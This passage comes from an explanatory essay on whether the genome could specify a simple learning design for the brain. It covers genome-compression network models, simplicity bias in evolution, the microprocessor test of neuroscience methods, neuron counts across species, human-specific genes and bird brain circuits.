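Compression also helped a simulated cheetah whose reward depended on its forward speed. Without compression, it often moved in odd ways, such as gliding along on its back. With a compressed network, it ran normally and adapted faster when the experimenters made gravity 50% stronger. But the compression was only 4.9-fold, far less than a real genome requires.

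The procedure is not much like evolution, because what the large network learns goes back into its "genome", whereas an animal's DNA does not record what the animal learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the method for efficiency. The compression ratios also leave out part of the description, because people designed the large network's layout and the parameter count does not include the neurons' labels. For the digits, those labels contain each pixel's position, which is useful information about an image.

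Barabási and colleagues built a model that is closer to biology. Each neuron has a level of activity for each of a few genes, and a table gives the effect of every pair of genes on the connection between two neurons. In matrix form:

W = X O Xᵀ

X holds the gene activity of each neuron, O is the table of interactions between genes, and W contains the resulting connection weights. To compute the weight from one neuron to another, the model multiplies three values for each pair of genes: the first gene's activity in the sending neuron, the second gene's activity in the receiving neuron, and the pair's entry in O. It then adds up the products. Training changes X and O but does not adjust W directly. In a spatial version, the neurons sit on a grid and each gene is most active around one point, so three numbers describe its activity across a layer.

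This version recognised over 80% of handwritten digits using about 160 numbers in place of more than 620,000 weights, a roughly 4,000-fold compression. Adding neurons to the grid would create more weights without requiring any more numbers. A ratio as large as Zador's 600,000 therefore doesn't by itself prevent the genome from specifying the brain's wiring, provided that the wiring is regular enough.

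Whether gene-like rules explain this result is less clear. As a control, Barabási and colleagues built weights from random patterns and trained only the proportions in which to mix them. For the network with a hidden layer, this did about as well as the gene-based version with the same number of parameters. Networks can seemingly recognise handwritten digits with few adjustable numbers under almost any scheme. On the colour photographs, the gene-based version of a small image network reached only 52.5% accuracy, compared with 50.6% for the ordinary version with as many parameters.

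### A genome needs a cell to read it

Any program needs a machine to run it, and a complicated machine can make a program look short, as with the 280-character image network that depends on a large software library. The arithmetic so far has left out the machine and treated the genome as a file whose size limits what it can produce. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, point out that a fertilised egg starts with proteins and packaged DNA that determine which genes can act first. The genome also does not have to encode the physics that folds proteins and helps shape tissues. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* goes further and treats genomic "encoding" as a metaphor, because factors outside the genome can alter the course of development without changing the DNA.

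These points weaken the case for treating the genome's size as a strict limit, but they hardly narrow the gap. The laws of physics are the same for a worm and a person, so they cannot account for the difference between their brains. As Mitchell and Cheney note, the parents' DNA directed the production of the egg's proteins and the packaging of its DNA, which means that much of what the egg adds also comes from DNA. Nobody has found anything in an egg that could hold 10^15 bits about where synapses should go.

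Non-functional DNA makes the gap wider. Estimates based on which sequences natural selection has preserved suggest that about a tenth of the human genome, or 600 million bits, is functional. Some of this builds other organs, such as the liver and skin, but many genes have several functions, so the brain's share can't be separated precisely.

The genome's size limits how complicated the inherited part of intelligence can be, but even a limit of 600 million bits is too high to show whether that part is simple. Nielsen's thousand-line program would take 320,000 bits at 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, so the functional part of the genome could hold nearly 1,900 programs of that length. That is plenty of room for Minsky's hundreds of specialised regions. The same genome could also contain one short learning rule and use nearly all the rest for keeping cells alive and building a body.

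Mitchell and Cheney's account of development suggests that the DNA may contain no separate passage for the learning rule, so the more direct approach of looking for one might find nothing. They reject the popular comparison of the genome to a blueprint, in which each part of the plan corresponds to a part of the product. A computer program is a closer comparison, but it suggests explicit instructions carried out in a fixed order. A recipe is better still, because the cook sets up the conditions and chemical reactions produce the result, but the comparison is too vague to model mathematically.

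Mitchell and Cheney's alternative is a generative model, a system that can produce new examples of a type, such as pictures of horses. One kind, the variational autoencoder, is a neural network with a narrow middle. The first half compresses each picture into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the second half, the decoder, expands them into a picture. Training adjusts both halves until the output resembles the input. In their analogy, evolution does the compressing over many generations, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo expands them into an animal. Unlike the network, the embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently.

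In such a model, a latent variable usually affects many features of the output, and each feature depends on many variables. Similarly, most traits depend on many DNA variants with tiny effects, and most variants affect several traits. Yet breeders can change one trait without changing others, much as some image generators can add glasses to a face without altering its age. Mitchell and Cheney suggest this is possible because particular combinations of variables control particular features, even when no single variable does.

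Their proposal is an analogy, and they have not tested it on the wiring of a brain. They list as open questions exactly what the latent variables are and how much self-organising physics contributes. But if they are broadly right, even a single simple learning rule could depend on thousands of genes. A long list of genes that affect the brain would then be weak evidence for hypothesis D, unless many of those genes acted mainly on particular regions.

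## What evolution tends to build, and why a simple design could be hard to see

We cannot tell from the size of the genome whether it contains one learning rule or hundreds of specialised programs, but the way evolution works might make one of the two more likely. Natural selection can only act on the variants that mutations produce, and mutations produce some forms far more often than others.

### Why random changes favour simple forms

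Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain this with monkeys typing at random. If a typewriter has 50 keys, the chance that a monkey types a particular string of 1,000 digits, such as "01" repeated 500 times, is 1 in 50^1000, or about 1 in 10^1699. But if the typing is run as a computer program, the monkey only has to type a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, and the chance of that is 1 in 50^21, or about 1 in 5 × 10^35. A string with no pattern has no such short program, so running the typing as a program doesn't make it similarly more likely.

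Genes are more like the program than the digits. A mutation changes the DNA, and development then turns the DNA into a body. Biologists call an organism's genes its genotype, the resulting form or trait its phenotype, and the relation between them the genotype-phenotype map. Johnston and colleagues argue that, for many of these maps, the probability P(p) that a random genotype produces the form p has an upper limit:

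P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

K(p) is an estimate of the form's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the map but not on the form. If a = 1 and b = 0, at most about one genotype in a thousand can produce a given 10-bit form, and at most one in a million can produce a given 20-bit form. A complex form therefore has to be rare, but a simple one can be common or rare.

This simplicity bias may arise because more genomes produce simple forms than complex ones. Suppose a genome has 100 bits and a form depends on only 10 of them. The other 90 bits can take any value, so 2^90 genomes produce that form. Only 2^60 genomes, about a billion times fewer, produce a form that depends on 40 bits. The review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) lists the bias among the proposed universal properties of genotype-phenotype maps and gives these unconstrained parts of the genome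 as a possible cause.

Selection doesn't always correct the bias, because a variant has to appear before selection can favour it. Johnston and colleagues call this effect the "arrival of the frequent". Suppose one mutation in 10,000 produces a useful form, and one in 10 billion produces a better one. The useful form will probably have spread through the population long before the better one appears.

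*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) reports this effect in simulations of biomorphs, branching stick figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate natural selection. Each figure has nine whole numbers as its genes. Simple figures had far more genotypes than complex ones. When two improvements were possible, the more common one often took over the population first, even though the rarer one was fitter. This happened only for a range of fitness values, so a large enough advantage can still overcome the bias.

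### Tests on molecules and simulated shapes

Many proteins work in groups that assemble themselves from separate units. Johnston and colleagues analysed 34,287 of these protein complexes from a public database. They measured the complexity of each by counting the different contact surfaces its units need to fit together. The most common arrangements were simple and highly symmetric. Symmetric arrangements were far more common among the six-unit complexes in the database than among all the arrangements that six units could form.

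Symmetry might also help proteins function, in which case selection could explain the pattern. To separate the two causes, Johnston and colleagues simulated the evolution of shapes made of square tiles, whose edges stick together if their labels match. Each genome specified the labels, and fitness depended only on how close the shape came to having 16 tiles. Of the 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes, the 17 most symmetric made up about 30% of the outcomes, roughly 230,000 times what they would if every shape were equally likely. Selection cannot have caused this bias, because all 16-tile shapes were equally fit.

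The simulated shapes and the real proteins showed a similar relation between complexity and frequency, although Johnston and colleagues think the close match is partly chance. The simulation shows that a bias in mutation is enough to produce a strong preference for symmetry, but it doesn't rule out that symmetric proteins also have an advantage. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis, 2026) still treats it as an open question whether nature's economical designs are common because they are useful or because evolution finds them more easily.

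Agrawal and colleagues also found the bias in shapes made of cubes, and their results show that simplicity differs from symmetry. A rod of four cubes and a square of four cubes have the same overall symmetry, but the rod takes more information to assemble. Four identical cubes can form a square if each attaches at a right angle to the last. Identical cubes that attach in a straight line would keep extending the rod forever, so a rod of fixed length needs different pieces at its ends. Random changes can more easily produce a structure that reuses the same parts and rules, and hypothesis C proposes that the cortex reuses them too.

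RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, provides a test on natural molecules. An RNA strand folds back on itself, and computers can predict from its sequence which parts will pair up. For strands of 30 units, about 3 million folding patterns are possible, but Johnston and colleagues found only 17,603 in a database of natural RNA, and these were mostly simple. How often each pattern occurred in nature correlated with how often random sequences produced it (r = 0.71). Martin and colleagues cite a result for strands of 126 units, in which researchers grouped the folds by broad shape. Out of about 10^12 possible shapes, the 68 found in nature were all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often. A random sequence is still unlikely to do anything useful, so selection was needed to pick out the sequences that work.

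Johnston and colleagues also studied a process, the cycle by which yeast cells grow and divide. They ran a model of it, with 60 equations and 156 adjustable parameters, using about 5 million random sets of parameter values. Simple patterns of chemical activity over time were the most common, and yeast's natural pattern was both the simplest and the most common. But each value was between a quarter and twice the natural one, so the natural pattern may have been common partly because the samples were all taken near the natural values.

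### The missing test on brains

No one has shown that this bias shaped the circuits of any brain. The closest work is *Developmental bias in evolution* (Psujek and Beer, 2008), which used a highly simplified model to simulate how a nervous system develops. Some forms appeared more often than others, and Martin and colleagues cite the model as another case in which simple forms were more common. The pattern of bias also varied strongly between genotypes, even those that produced the same form. The forms that mutation tends to produce may therefore depend a great deal on a lineage's starting genotype.

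Results from molecules may not carry over to brains. Johnston and colleagues note that the bias may be weak in complex traits that depend on many genes, as most brain traits do. The theory also assumes that the same genotype always produces the same form, so Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, expect it to fail for patterns that vary because of random gene activity and a changing environment. At best, then, it could apply to brain features shared by every member of a species, but not to individual synapses.

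Dingle and colleagues tested a related formula, which gives an upper limit on how often a mutation turns one form into another, on five more complicated or less direct models. These included models of a daily biological clock and the growth of seals' teeth. The predicted bias appeared in every model except perhaps a simplified one of protein folding. But the formula rarely passed all three of their increasingly strict tests. The bias seems widespread, but its strength is hard to predict even in systems far simpler than a brain.

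Ocklenburg and Mundorf replied to the original argument in *Symmetry and asymmetry in biological structures* (2022), calling it compelling but too one-sided. They cited a brain-imaging study in which 91.1% of cortical regions differed in surface area between the left and right sides, and 76.5% in thickness. They argued that asymmetry lets a brain do several things at once, avoids duplicate processing and prevents the two halves from competing to control the body. Selection would then push complex organs away from the symmetric forms that mutation produces more often.

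The percentages are less damaging than they sound, because the study covered 17,141 people, and in a sample that large even a tiny average difference becomes statistically significant. In *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (2022), Johnston and colleagues accepted that asymmetry can be useful in brains but noted that symmetry is only one kind of simplicity. The lungs, for example, branch through a fairly simple process that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, and the result need not be symmetric. The researchers suggested that brain structure might be similar but offered no evidence.

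In their reply, they also predicted that early forms of a structure should be simpler than later ones, and that random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. They had evidence of this kind for teeth and leaves, but left open whether it holds for brains. The predictions limit what the bias can show about human intelligence. If evolution finds more rare and complicated forms as it has more time, a highly evolved brain could be one of the places where the bias matters least.

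### Tinkering and accidental complexity

Selection can build things that have no short description. Dawkins illustrated this with a 28-character phrase from *Hamlet*. On a typewriter with 27 keys, the chance of typing it at random is about 1 in 10^40. But if each correct letter stays in place once typed, the phrase takes only about 28 × 27 = 756 keystrokes. The method works for any phrase, however irregular, as long as each correct letter is an improvement by itself. Many of the mechanisms in hypothesis D could have accumulated this way, since a circuit that detects falling objects is useful whether or not the animal can also recognise faces.

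The biologist François Jacob made a related argument in his 1977 essay *Evolution and Tinkering*. Evolution is more like a tinkerer who makes things from whatever is lying around than an engineer who can start with a plan and order the right materials, because each new structure has to be modified from one that already works. Jacob compared the growth of the neocortex on top of an older nervous system to fitting a jet engine to a horse cart. The comparison suggests that the brain as a whole will be untidy, but the neocortex, like the jet engine, could still have a single, coherent design. So tinkering is good evidence against a simple account of the whole brain, but much weaker evidence against a simple account of the cortex.

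Some complexity may not even be useful. Biologists have proposed a process called constructive neutral evolution, which can make a system more complicated without making it better:

1. Protein A does a job by itself.
2. Protein B happens to stick to A, with no effect on the job.
3. A mutation damages A, but B's presence makes up for the damage.
4. A now needs B, so selection preserves both.

In 2012, Joseph Thornton's laboratory found a similar case in a molecular pump that fungi use. A ring in the pump once had two kinds of protein and now has three. The researchers reconstructed the ancestral proteins and found that one gene had duplicated, after which each copy lost a different part of the original's ability to bind its neighbours. The ring then needed both copies, although neither had gained a new function. If this happens in brains, a gene or type of cell could be essential for learning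 without adding anything to the brain's learning method.

Evolved mechanisms can be strange. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to configure a chip with software-adjustable internal connections so that it could tell a low tone from a high one. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes the result in his essay *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. The circuit used only 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the task. It behaved differently on other chips of the same model, and it did not use all its transistors as on-off switches. Some parts seemed to affect each other through electromagnetic fields or the power supply. Thompson's paper did not explain how the circuit worked.

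The chip is good evidence that selection will use any physical effect that helps, whether or not an engineer would recognise it as part of the design. But Thompson at first selected the circuit on a single chip, so it could depend on that chip's quirks. Brains have to work in many individuals with different genes, diets and temperatures, which should favour mechanisms that depend less on such details.

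The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram proposed a much simpler model of evolution than any of these systems. It uses cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once by the same rule. Wolfram (2024) treats the rule as the genotype and the pattern it produces as the phenotype. *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (Houghton, 2025) uses a version in which each cell has three possible states and a rule's fitness is the number of updates before its pattern dies out. If a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, the rule is a table with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 entries. In *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, Wolfram changes the rule one entry at a time and keeps each change that does not reduce fitness. This procedure produces intricate, long-lived patterns.

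These patterns are simple by Kolmogorov's measure, even though they look like evidence against simplicity bias. A table of 27 entries with three options each holds only about 43 bits, so a short program that contains the table can reproduce the whole pattern. Standard compression software can miss this simplicity, as it would with the digits of pi, and Dingle and colleagues list this among the cases where the bias may appear to fail. Wolfram thinks that running such a rule is often the quickest way to find out what it will do. An evolved brain could likewise have a short inherited description and still work in a way that nobody can explain briefly.

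### Many tools and a way to combine them

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested a position between one simple algorithm and a fixed collection of specialised mechanisms. He starts from single-celled organisms, some of which can live on many different foods because they make a wide range of enzymes, including many they do not need in their current surroundings. Making these enzymes takes a lot of resources, but it gives the organisms many ways to turn one chemical into another, so random mutations can find new pathways without breaking the old ones. Hanson also cites a toy problem in which evolution easily finds new functions for circuits with 16 logic gates, but not for circuits with four.

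A general brain could work in a similar way, with a very large set of mental tools and some simple, general methods for finding useful combinations of them. Evolution may have refined each tool for a particular purpose, but general intelligence would come mostly from the number of tools and the ability to recombine them. Genes, individual learning and culture could each do part of the search, at different speeds. Hanson points out that people use less of the brain for a task as they get better at it, and can often recover abilities after brain damage. Both would make sense if the brain tried many combinations of tools at first and had several ways to do most tasks.

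A brain built from many copies of a single learning circuit could also become more efficient with practice, and its intact copies could take over from damaged ones, so these observations do not favour Hanson's view over hypothesis C. His proposal also doesn't specify how the brain finds useful combinations of tools, which is the hardest part. With 100 tools, there are 10^20 possible sequences of ten, and a brain trying a million per second would need about 3 million years to try them all. The search must therefore rely on good guesses about which combinations are worth trying. If a simple learning rule supplied those guesses, it would explain much of what makes the brain general, and the tools would mainly make the brain faster.

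### How cells, additions and memories could hide a simple design

Neuroscientists have not found a simple algorithm in the brain. How strongly this suggests that none exists depends on whether their methods would have detected one.

Byrnes argues that what a circuit does can be far easier to understand than how its cells do it. His main example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a group of about 30 neurons that drives the movements of a crab's or lobster's stomach. Researchers have known its wiring for decades, but according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes, they still cannot fully explain how it works. Yet its function is to produce a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of code. Byrnes thinks that people must likewise be able to work out anything useful that a brain circuit does and why it helps, and write ordinary software that does the same.

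Byrnes is most confident of this for the neocortex, which he sees as a fairly uniform machine for predicting and for choosing actions that bring rewards. He is much less confident about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region that helps control hunger, fear and other drives. An instinct there might help in 500 situations that our ancestors faced and do harm in 499 others, and so have no tidy explanation. He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than the complete design of a microscopic worm's nervous system.

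The stomach rhythm suits Byrnes's argument because its function is easy to state. "Carry on a conversation" is also easy to state, but a description of which replies suit which circumstances would be enormous. So the argument works better for the process that learns to hold conversations than for the finished ability. It also depends on his view that the cortex is fairly uniform, which is part of the dispute. He calls his belief that researchers already roughly understand the cortex a gut feeling.

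Later additions could hide a simple process too. The brain contains many glial cells, which are non-neuronal cells that interact with neurons. Byrnes speculates that removing them would disrupt many of the brain's computations, but that evolution would have produced much the same circuits if they had never existed. This resembles constructive neutral evolution, in which a part becomes necessary only because other parts have come to depend on it. If learning stops when an experimenter removes a part, then this brain needs that part, but other brains with the same learning rule might not.

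Learned content is a third source of clutter, as it is in trained artificial networks. An adult brain holds decades of learning, much of it stored in the same synapses that process new information. Someone who examines those synapses sees the results of learning mixed with the machinery that produced them.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could find a known design. They applied them to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Commodore 64, while it started up three video games. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, then moves on to the next. This is a small process with a memory attached, as in hypothesis A, and the differences between the games are in the memory, not the processor.

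Jonas and Kording first removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed, because they performed basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that the other two games happened not to need. A neuroscientist who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that some transistors were for Donkey Kong and others for Space Invaders.

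Other methods were also misleading. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some transistors switched on more often at certain levels of screen brightness but had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method that summarised all the activity picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. These are real parts of the design, but they do not explain how the chip processes information.

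The results are a serious warning about evidence for hypothesis D, which often comes from patients who lose one ability after damage to one part of the brain. Damage can remove only one ability even when the damaged part is not specialised for it. But a brain differs from a processor in many ways, and Jonas and Kording used only simple versions of each method. They also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation instead of starting a game. Neuroscientists can sometimes design tasks that isolate one brain function better than starting a game does on the chip, although Jonas and Kording doubt that any task uses only one.

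### The risk of an untestable theory

If a simple design can be hidden in this many ways, its supporters can explain away almost any anatomical result. They could count regular anatomy as evidence for one simple circuit and dismiss irregular anatomy as clutter on top of it.

Jonas and Kording describe a similar problem with guessing at models of the brain. If the brain is simple, someone may eventually guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but if it is not, guessing may never succeed. Decades of failure therefore fit both possibilities, although they should make us somewhat less confident that a simple model exists.

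Kolmogorov complexity has the same asymmetry. Anyone can prove that an object has a short description by producing one, but there is no general method for proving that no short description exists. The claim that intelligence has a simple explanation is therefore much easier to confirm than to refute. Minsky's claim that there is no trick is easier to refute, because a single short program that learned as broadly and efficiently as a person would be enough. Even if such a program existed, the human brain might work by many mechanisms.

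Supporters of a simple design can make their theory testable by saying in advance which parts of the brain are clutter and what would happen without them. For example, someone who believes that all cortical areas run one algorithm could name a difference between two areas that should not matter, and predict that both areas would still learn if an experimenter removed that difference. Supporters would also have to count every exception as part of the theory, so a 100-line learning rule that needs 10,000 lines of special cases to learn what a person learns would count as 10,100 lines.

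## What comparing species shows

If an animal reasons well without some part of the human brain, that part is probably not essential to intelligence. Comparing species can therefore help separate a simple design for intelligence from the brain's other features. It also gives some idea of how much had to change for an ape's brain to become a human one.

### The argument from speed

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split six or seven million years ago. Six million years is 240,000 generations of 25 years each. In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane estimated that selection can replace one version of a gene with a better one about once every 300 generations, which would allow about 800 replacements across the whole body. Later geneticists disputed his estimate, partly because selection can act on many genes at once, so the real number of replacements may be several times higher. Even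 so, a few thousand small changes could build only a few new mental abilities if each one needed its own circuit with many coordinated parts. Growing more of an existing circuit might take only a handful of changes.

Zador applies similar reasoning to a longer period. The basic layout of the neocortex already existed about 100 million years ago, when placental mammals appeared, while modern humans emerged only a few hundred thousand years ago. He sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. In 2019 he suggested that the gap between a mouse and a person might be much smaller than the gap between the AI of the time and a mouse. Language models have since learned to write and prove theorems without first learning to climb or forage, so machines at least don't have to gain abilities in the order they evolved. Zador's claim about brains doesn't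 depend on that order. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* likewise states that primates have almost all the brain structures and cell types of mice, but adds the important caveat that the species differ enough to make results from mice hard to apply in human medicine.

The argument from speed puts a limit on how much the brain could have changed after the split, but not on how complicated it already was. Minsky could accept this and reply that the ape brain already contained hundreds of specialised mechanisms, which then grew. A small genetic change can also have a large effect. One mutation might have added a new operation, such as putting one thought inside another, rather than expanding an existing one.

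### Neuron counts

Azevedo and colleagues (2009) tested whether the human brain has an unusual number of cells for a primate brain of its size. They turned the brains of four men into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons and counted the nuclei in samples. The brains had an average of 86 billion neurons and 85 billion other cells.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013), in her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution*, compares this result with counts from other mammals. The mass of the brain, M, rises with its number of neurons, N, in different ways in different groups:

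rodents: M ∝ N^1.5

primates: M ∝ N

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is more than 30 times as heavy, because its neurons are also larger, whereas a primate brain with ten times as many is only ten or eleven times as heavy. A 1.5-kilogram brain that followed the rodent pattern would have 12 billion neurons, about a seventh as many as a human brain of the same weight.

The human brain fits the primate rule, which is what Herculano-Houzel means by a "scaled-up primate brain". It has as many neurons and other cells as expected for a primate brain of its size, with the expected proportions in the cortex and in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. But it is not an exact enlargement of a smaller primate brain. Across primates, the number of cortical neurons that communicate through long-distance fibres rises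 only as N^0.84, where N is the total number of neurons in the cortex. When a cortex has ten times as many neurons, the share with such fibres is about 31% lower, so bigger brains rely more on local connections.

Herculano-Houzel suggests that other apes have fewer neurons than humans because they couldn't get enough food to support more, not because their brains are designed differently. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 516 kilocalories, and cooking would have made this energy easier to get. She estimates from the size of fossil skulls that *Australopithecus* and its close relatives had 27 to 35 billion neurons and *Homo erectus* had 62 billion. These estimates assume that the primate rule held for extinct species, so they cannot be evidence for the rule.

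Elephants have larger brains than people. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports a count of the neurons in one elephant's brain. The table compares the elephant with humans and two other apes. The figures for the other apes are estimates, and those for the cortex come from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016).

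| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion (predicted) | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion (predicted) | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant (one animal) | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant's cerebellum held 97.5% of its neurons, perhaps because the cerebellum helps to control the trunk. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than the whole brain, is linked to human cognitive abilities. They had earlier proposed the combined number in the cortex and cerebellum, but that would put the elephant far ahead of humans, so the elephant data that support the new hypothesis also helped to shape it.

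Whales may be a more serious problem. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) sampled slices of neocortex from long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins, and estimated that the whole neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number. Herculano-Houzel had thought that even a 3.65-kilogram whale brain would probably have only about 21 billion neurons in total. If the higher count is right, either pilot whales are far more intelligent than anyone has shown, or the number of cortical neurons is not enough to explain what people can do.

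The elephant count also counts against the simplest form of hypothesis C, in which a bigger cortex contains more copies of an identical column. An elephant has about 10,800 neurons under each square millimetre of cortical surface, a human about 80,000 and a squirrel monkey about 123,000. The columns therefore cannot be exact copies across species, though they could still run the same algorithm with different numbers of cells.

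The parts of the human cortex did not all grow equally. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites an old measurement by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but 17% of the chimpanzee's. Research reported by Neuroscience News found no relative increase in the number of prefrontal neurons. The two studies measured different things, and anatomists disagree about where the prefrontal cortex begins. *A Brain for Speech* suggests that the prefrontal cortex expanded together with other higher areas, while areas for basic sensation and movement changed less. This is still growth of an existing design, but selection or development must have favoured some areas over others.

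### Genes that only humans have

Studies of three genes give some idea of how this growth happened. Each gene began as an incomplete copy of an older one, and among living species only humans have a working version.

*NOTCH2NL* keeps the stem cells of the developing cortex dividing for longer before they turn into neurons, so they produce more neurons (Fiddes et al., 2018; Suzuki et al., 2018). *ARHGAP11B* increases the number of a later type of dividing cell. When Florio and colleagues (2015) put it into mouse embryos, the normally smooth cortex began to fold in some of them. Heide and colleagues (2020) then gave the gene to marmoset fetuses, which developed a larger and more folded cortex. *SRGAP2C* slows the development of synapses and lets each neuron form more of them (Charrier et al., 2012). Schmidt and colleagues (2021) engineered mice in which certain cortical neurons carried the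 gene. These neurons received more connections from elsewhere in the cortex, and the mice became better at learning to tell things apart by touch.

All three genes change amounts and timing, which fits the argument from speed. The mice with *SRGAP2C* are the best evidence, because their brains could use the extra connections without any other human gene. But extra cells and synapses are the easiest effects to notice in an embryo or a dish, and a gene that slightly altered a learning rule would be much harder to find. Nobody knows how much of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees these three genes explain.

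### How much of the difference is culture

A human cortex has only about two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet only people build telescopes. This may be partly because people inherit far more knowledge from one another.

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick as a tool. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of these right. Other tests concerned social skills, such as learning a solution by watching someone or understanding what a person is pointing at. The children got about 74% of these right, and the apes got about half as many.

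This evidence suggests that children start with a particular advantage in learning from other people, and that much of the rest of the human advantage comes from culture. That looks more like a specialised mechanism, as in hypothesis D, than a general increase in brainpower. However, the children watched and interacted with their own species, whereas the apes had to interact with humans, which could have lowered the apes' social scores. A child of two and a half also has years of brain development ahead, so equal scores at that age don't imply that adult humans and chimpanzees reason equally well about physical things.

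The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people are not very capable without know-how passed down from earlier generations. He describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate. The Yandruwandha had learned over many generations to prepare it in a way that removed a toxin. Burke and Wills did not work out all the steps in the weeks they had, and both died.

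If Henrich is right, much of what separates people from apes is learned, and evolution had less to add to the brain than we might guess from our technology. Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees raised in human homes do not acquire language as children do. The remaining difference could be small. A slight improvement in copying others might let knowledge build up over generations instead of being lost, even if brains then stayed the same.

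### Reasoning without a six-layered cortex

Birds allow a different test, because their ancestors separated from ours about 320 million years ago. The bird brain region that corresponds most broadly to the cortex is the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Mammals have a pallium too, and the neocortex grows from part of it. *Molecular biology of serotonergic systems in avian brains* explains that most of the bird pallium consists of clusters of neurons, with no obvious layers.

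Some birds nevertheless reason well. Von Bayern and colleagues (2018) put food out of reach of eight New Caledonian crows and gave them only short sticks and tubes. Four of the crows joined pieces to make a tool long enough to reach the food, although nobody had trained them to. Bastos and Taylor (2020) showed kea, a New Zealand parrot, two jars with different mixtures of rewarding and unrewarding tokens. The kea tended to choose a token that a person had drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of rewarding ones, even when the other jar contained just as many rewarding tokens. They also took into account whether a barrier stopped the person from reaching part of a jar.

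Parrots and crows have small brains, but Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that their neurons are very densely packed. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, slightly more than a rhesus monkey has in its much larger cortex. So having many neurons may matter for intelligence in both birds and primates, apparently without the need for the six layers found in the mammalian cortex.

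The bird pallium may also be wired more like a cortex than its appearance suggests. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten noticed that sensory signals follow similar routes in birds and mammals. *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* recounts his proposal that both groups inherited the same circuit from a common ancestor. Stacho and colleagues (2020) later traced fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls, partly by measuring how thin slices altered polarised light. In the sensory areas they found fibres crossing at right angles and repeated local circuits, much as in the cortex.

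Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tested Karten's idea by studying how the circuits develop. In each circuit, one group of neurons receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them and a third sends the result out of the pallium. The researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then compared the results with those for mice and geckos. In the chick's main sensory region, the receiving neurons form first. In the mouse, other cortical neurons form before the receiving neurons, and the combining neurons form last. The chick's circuit also grows from a part of the embryonic pallium that in mammals mostly produces areas for smell and emotion. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mouse's order and another that develops in the chick's.

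Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuit evolved separately in birds and mammals. One of them, Marco Grillo, compared this with the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The conclusion depends on the assumption that circuits inherited from a common ancestor must keep the same developmental origin. Some biologists instead treat cells with matching gene activity as inherited, wherever they form.

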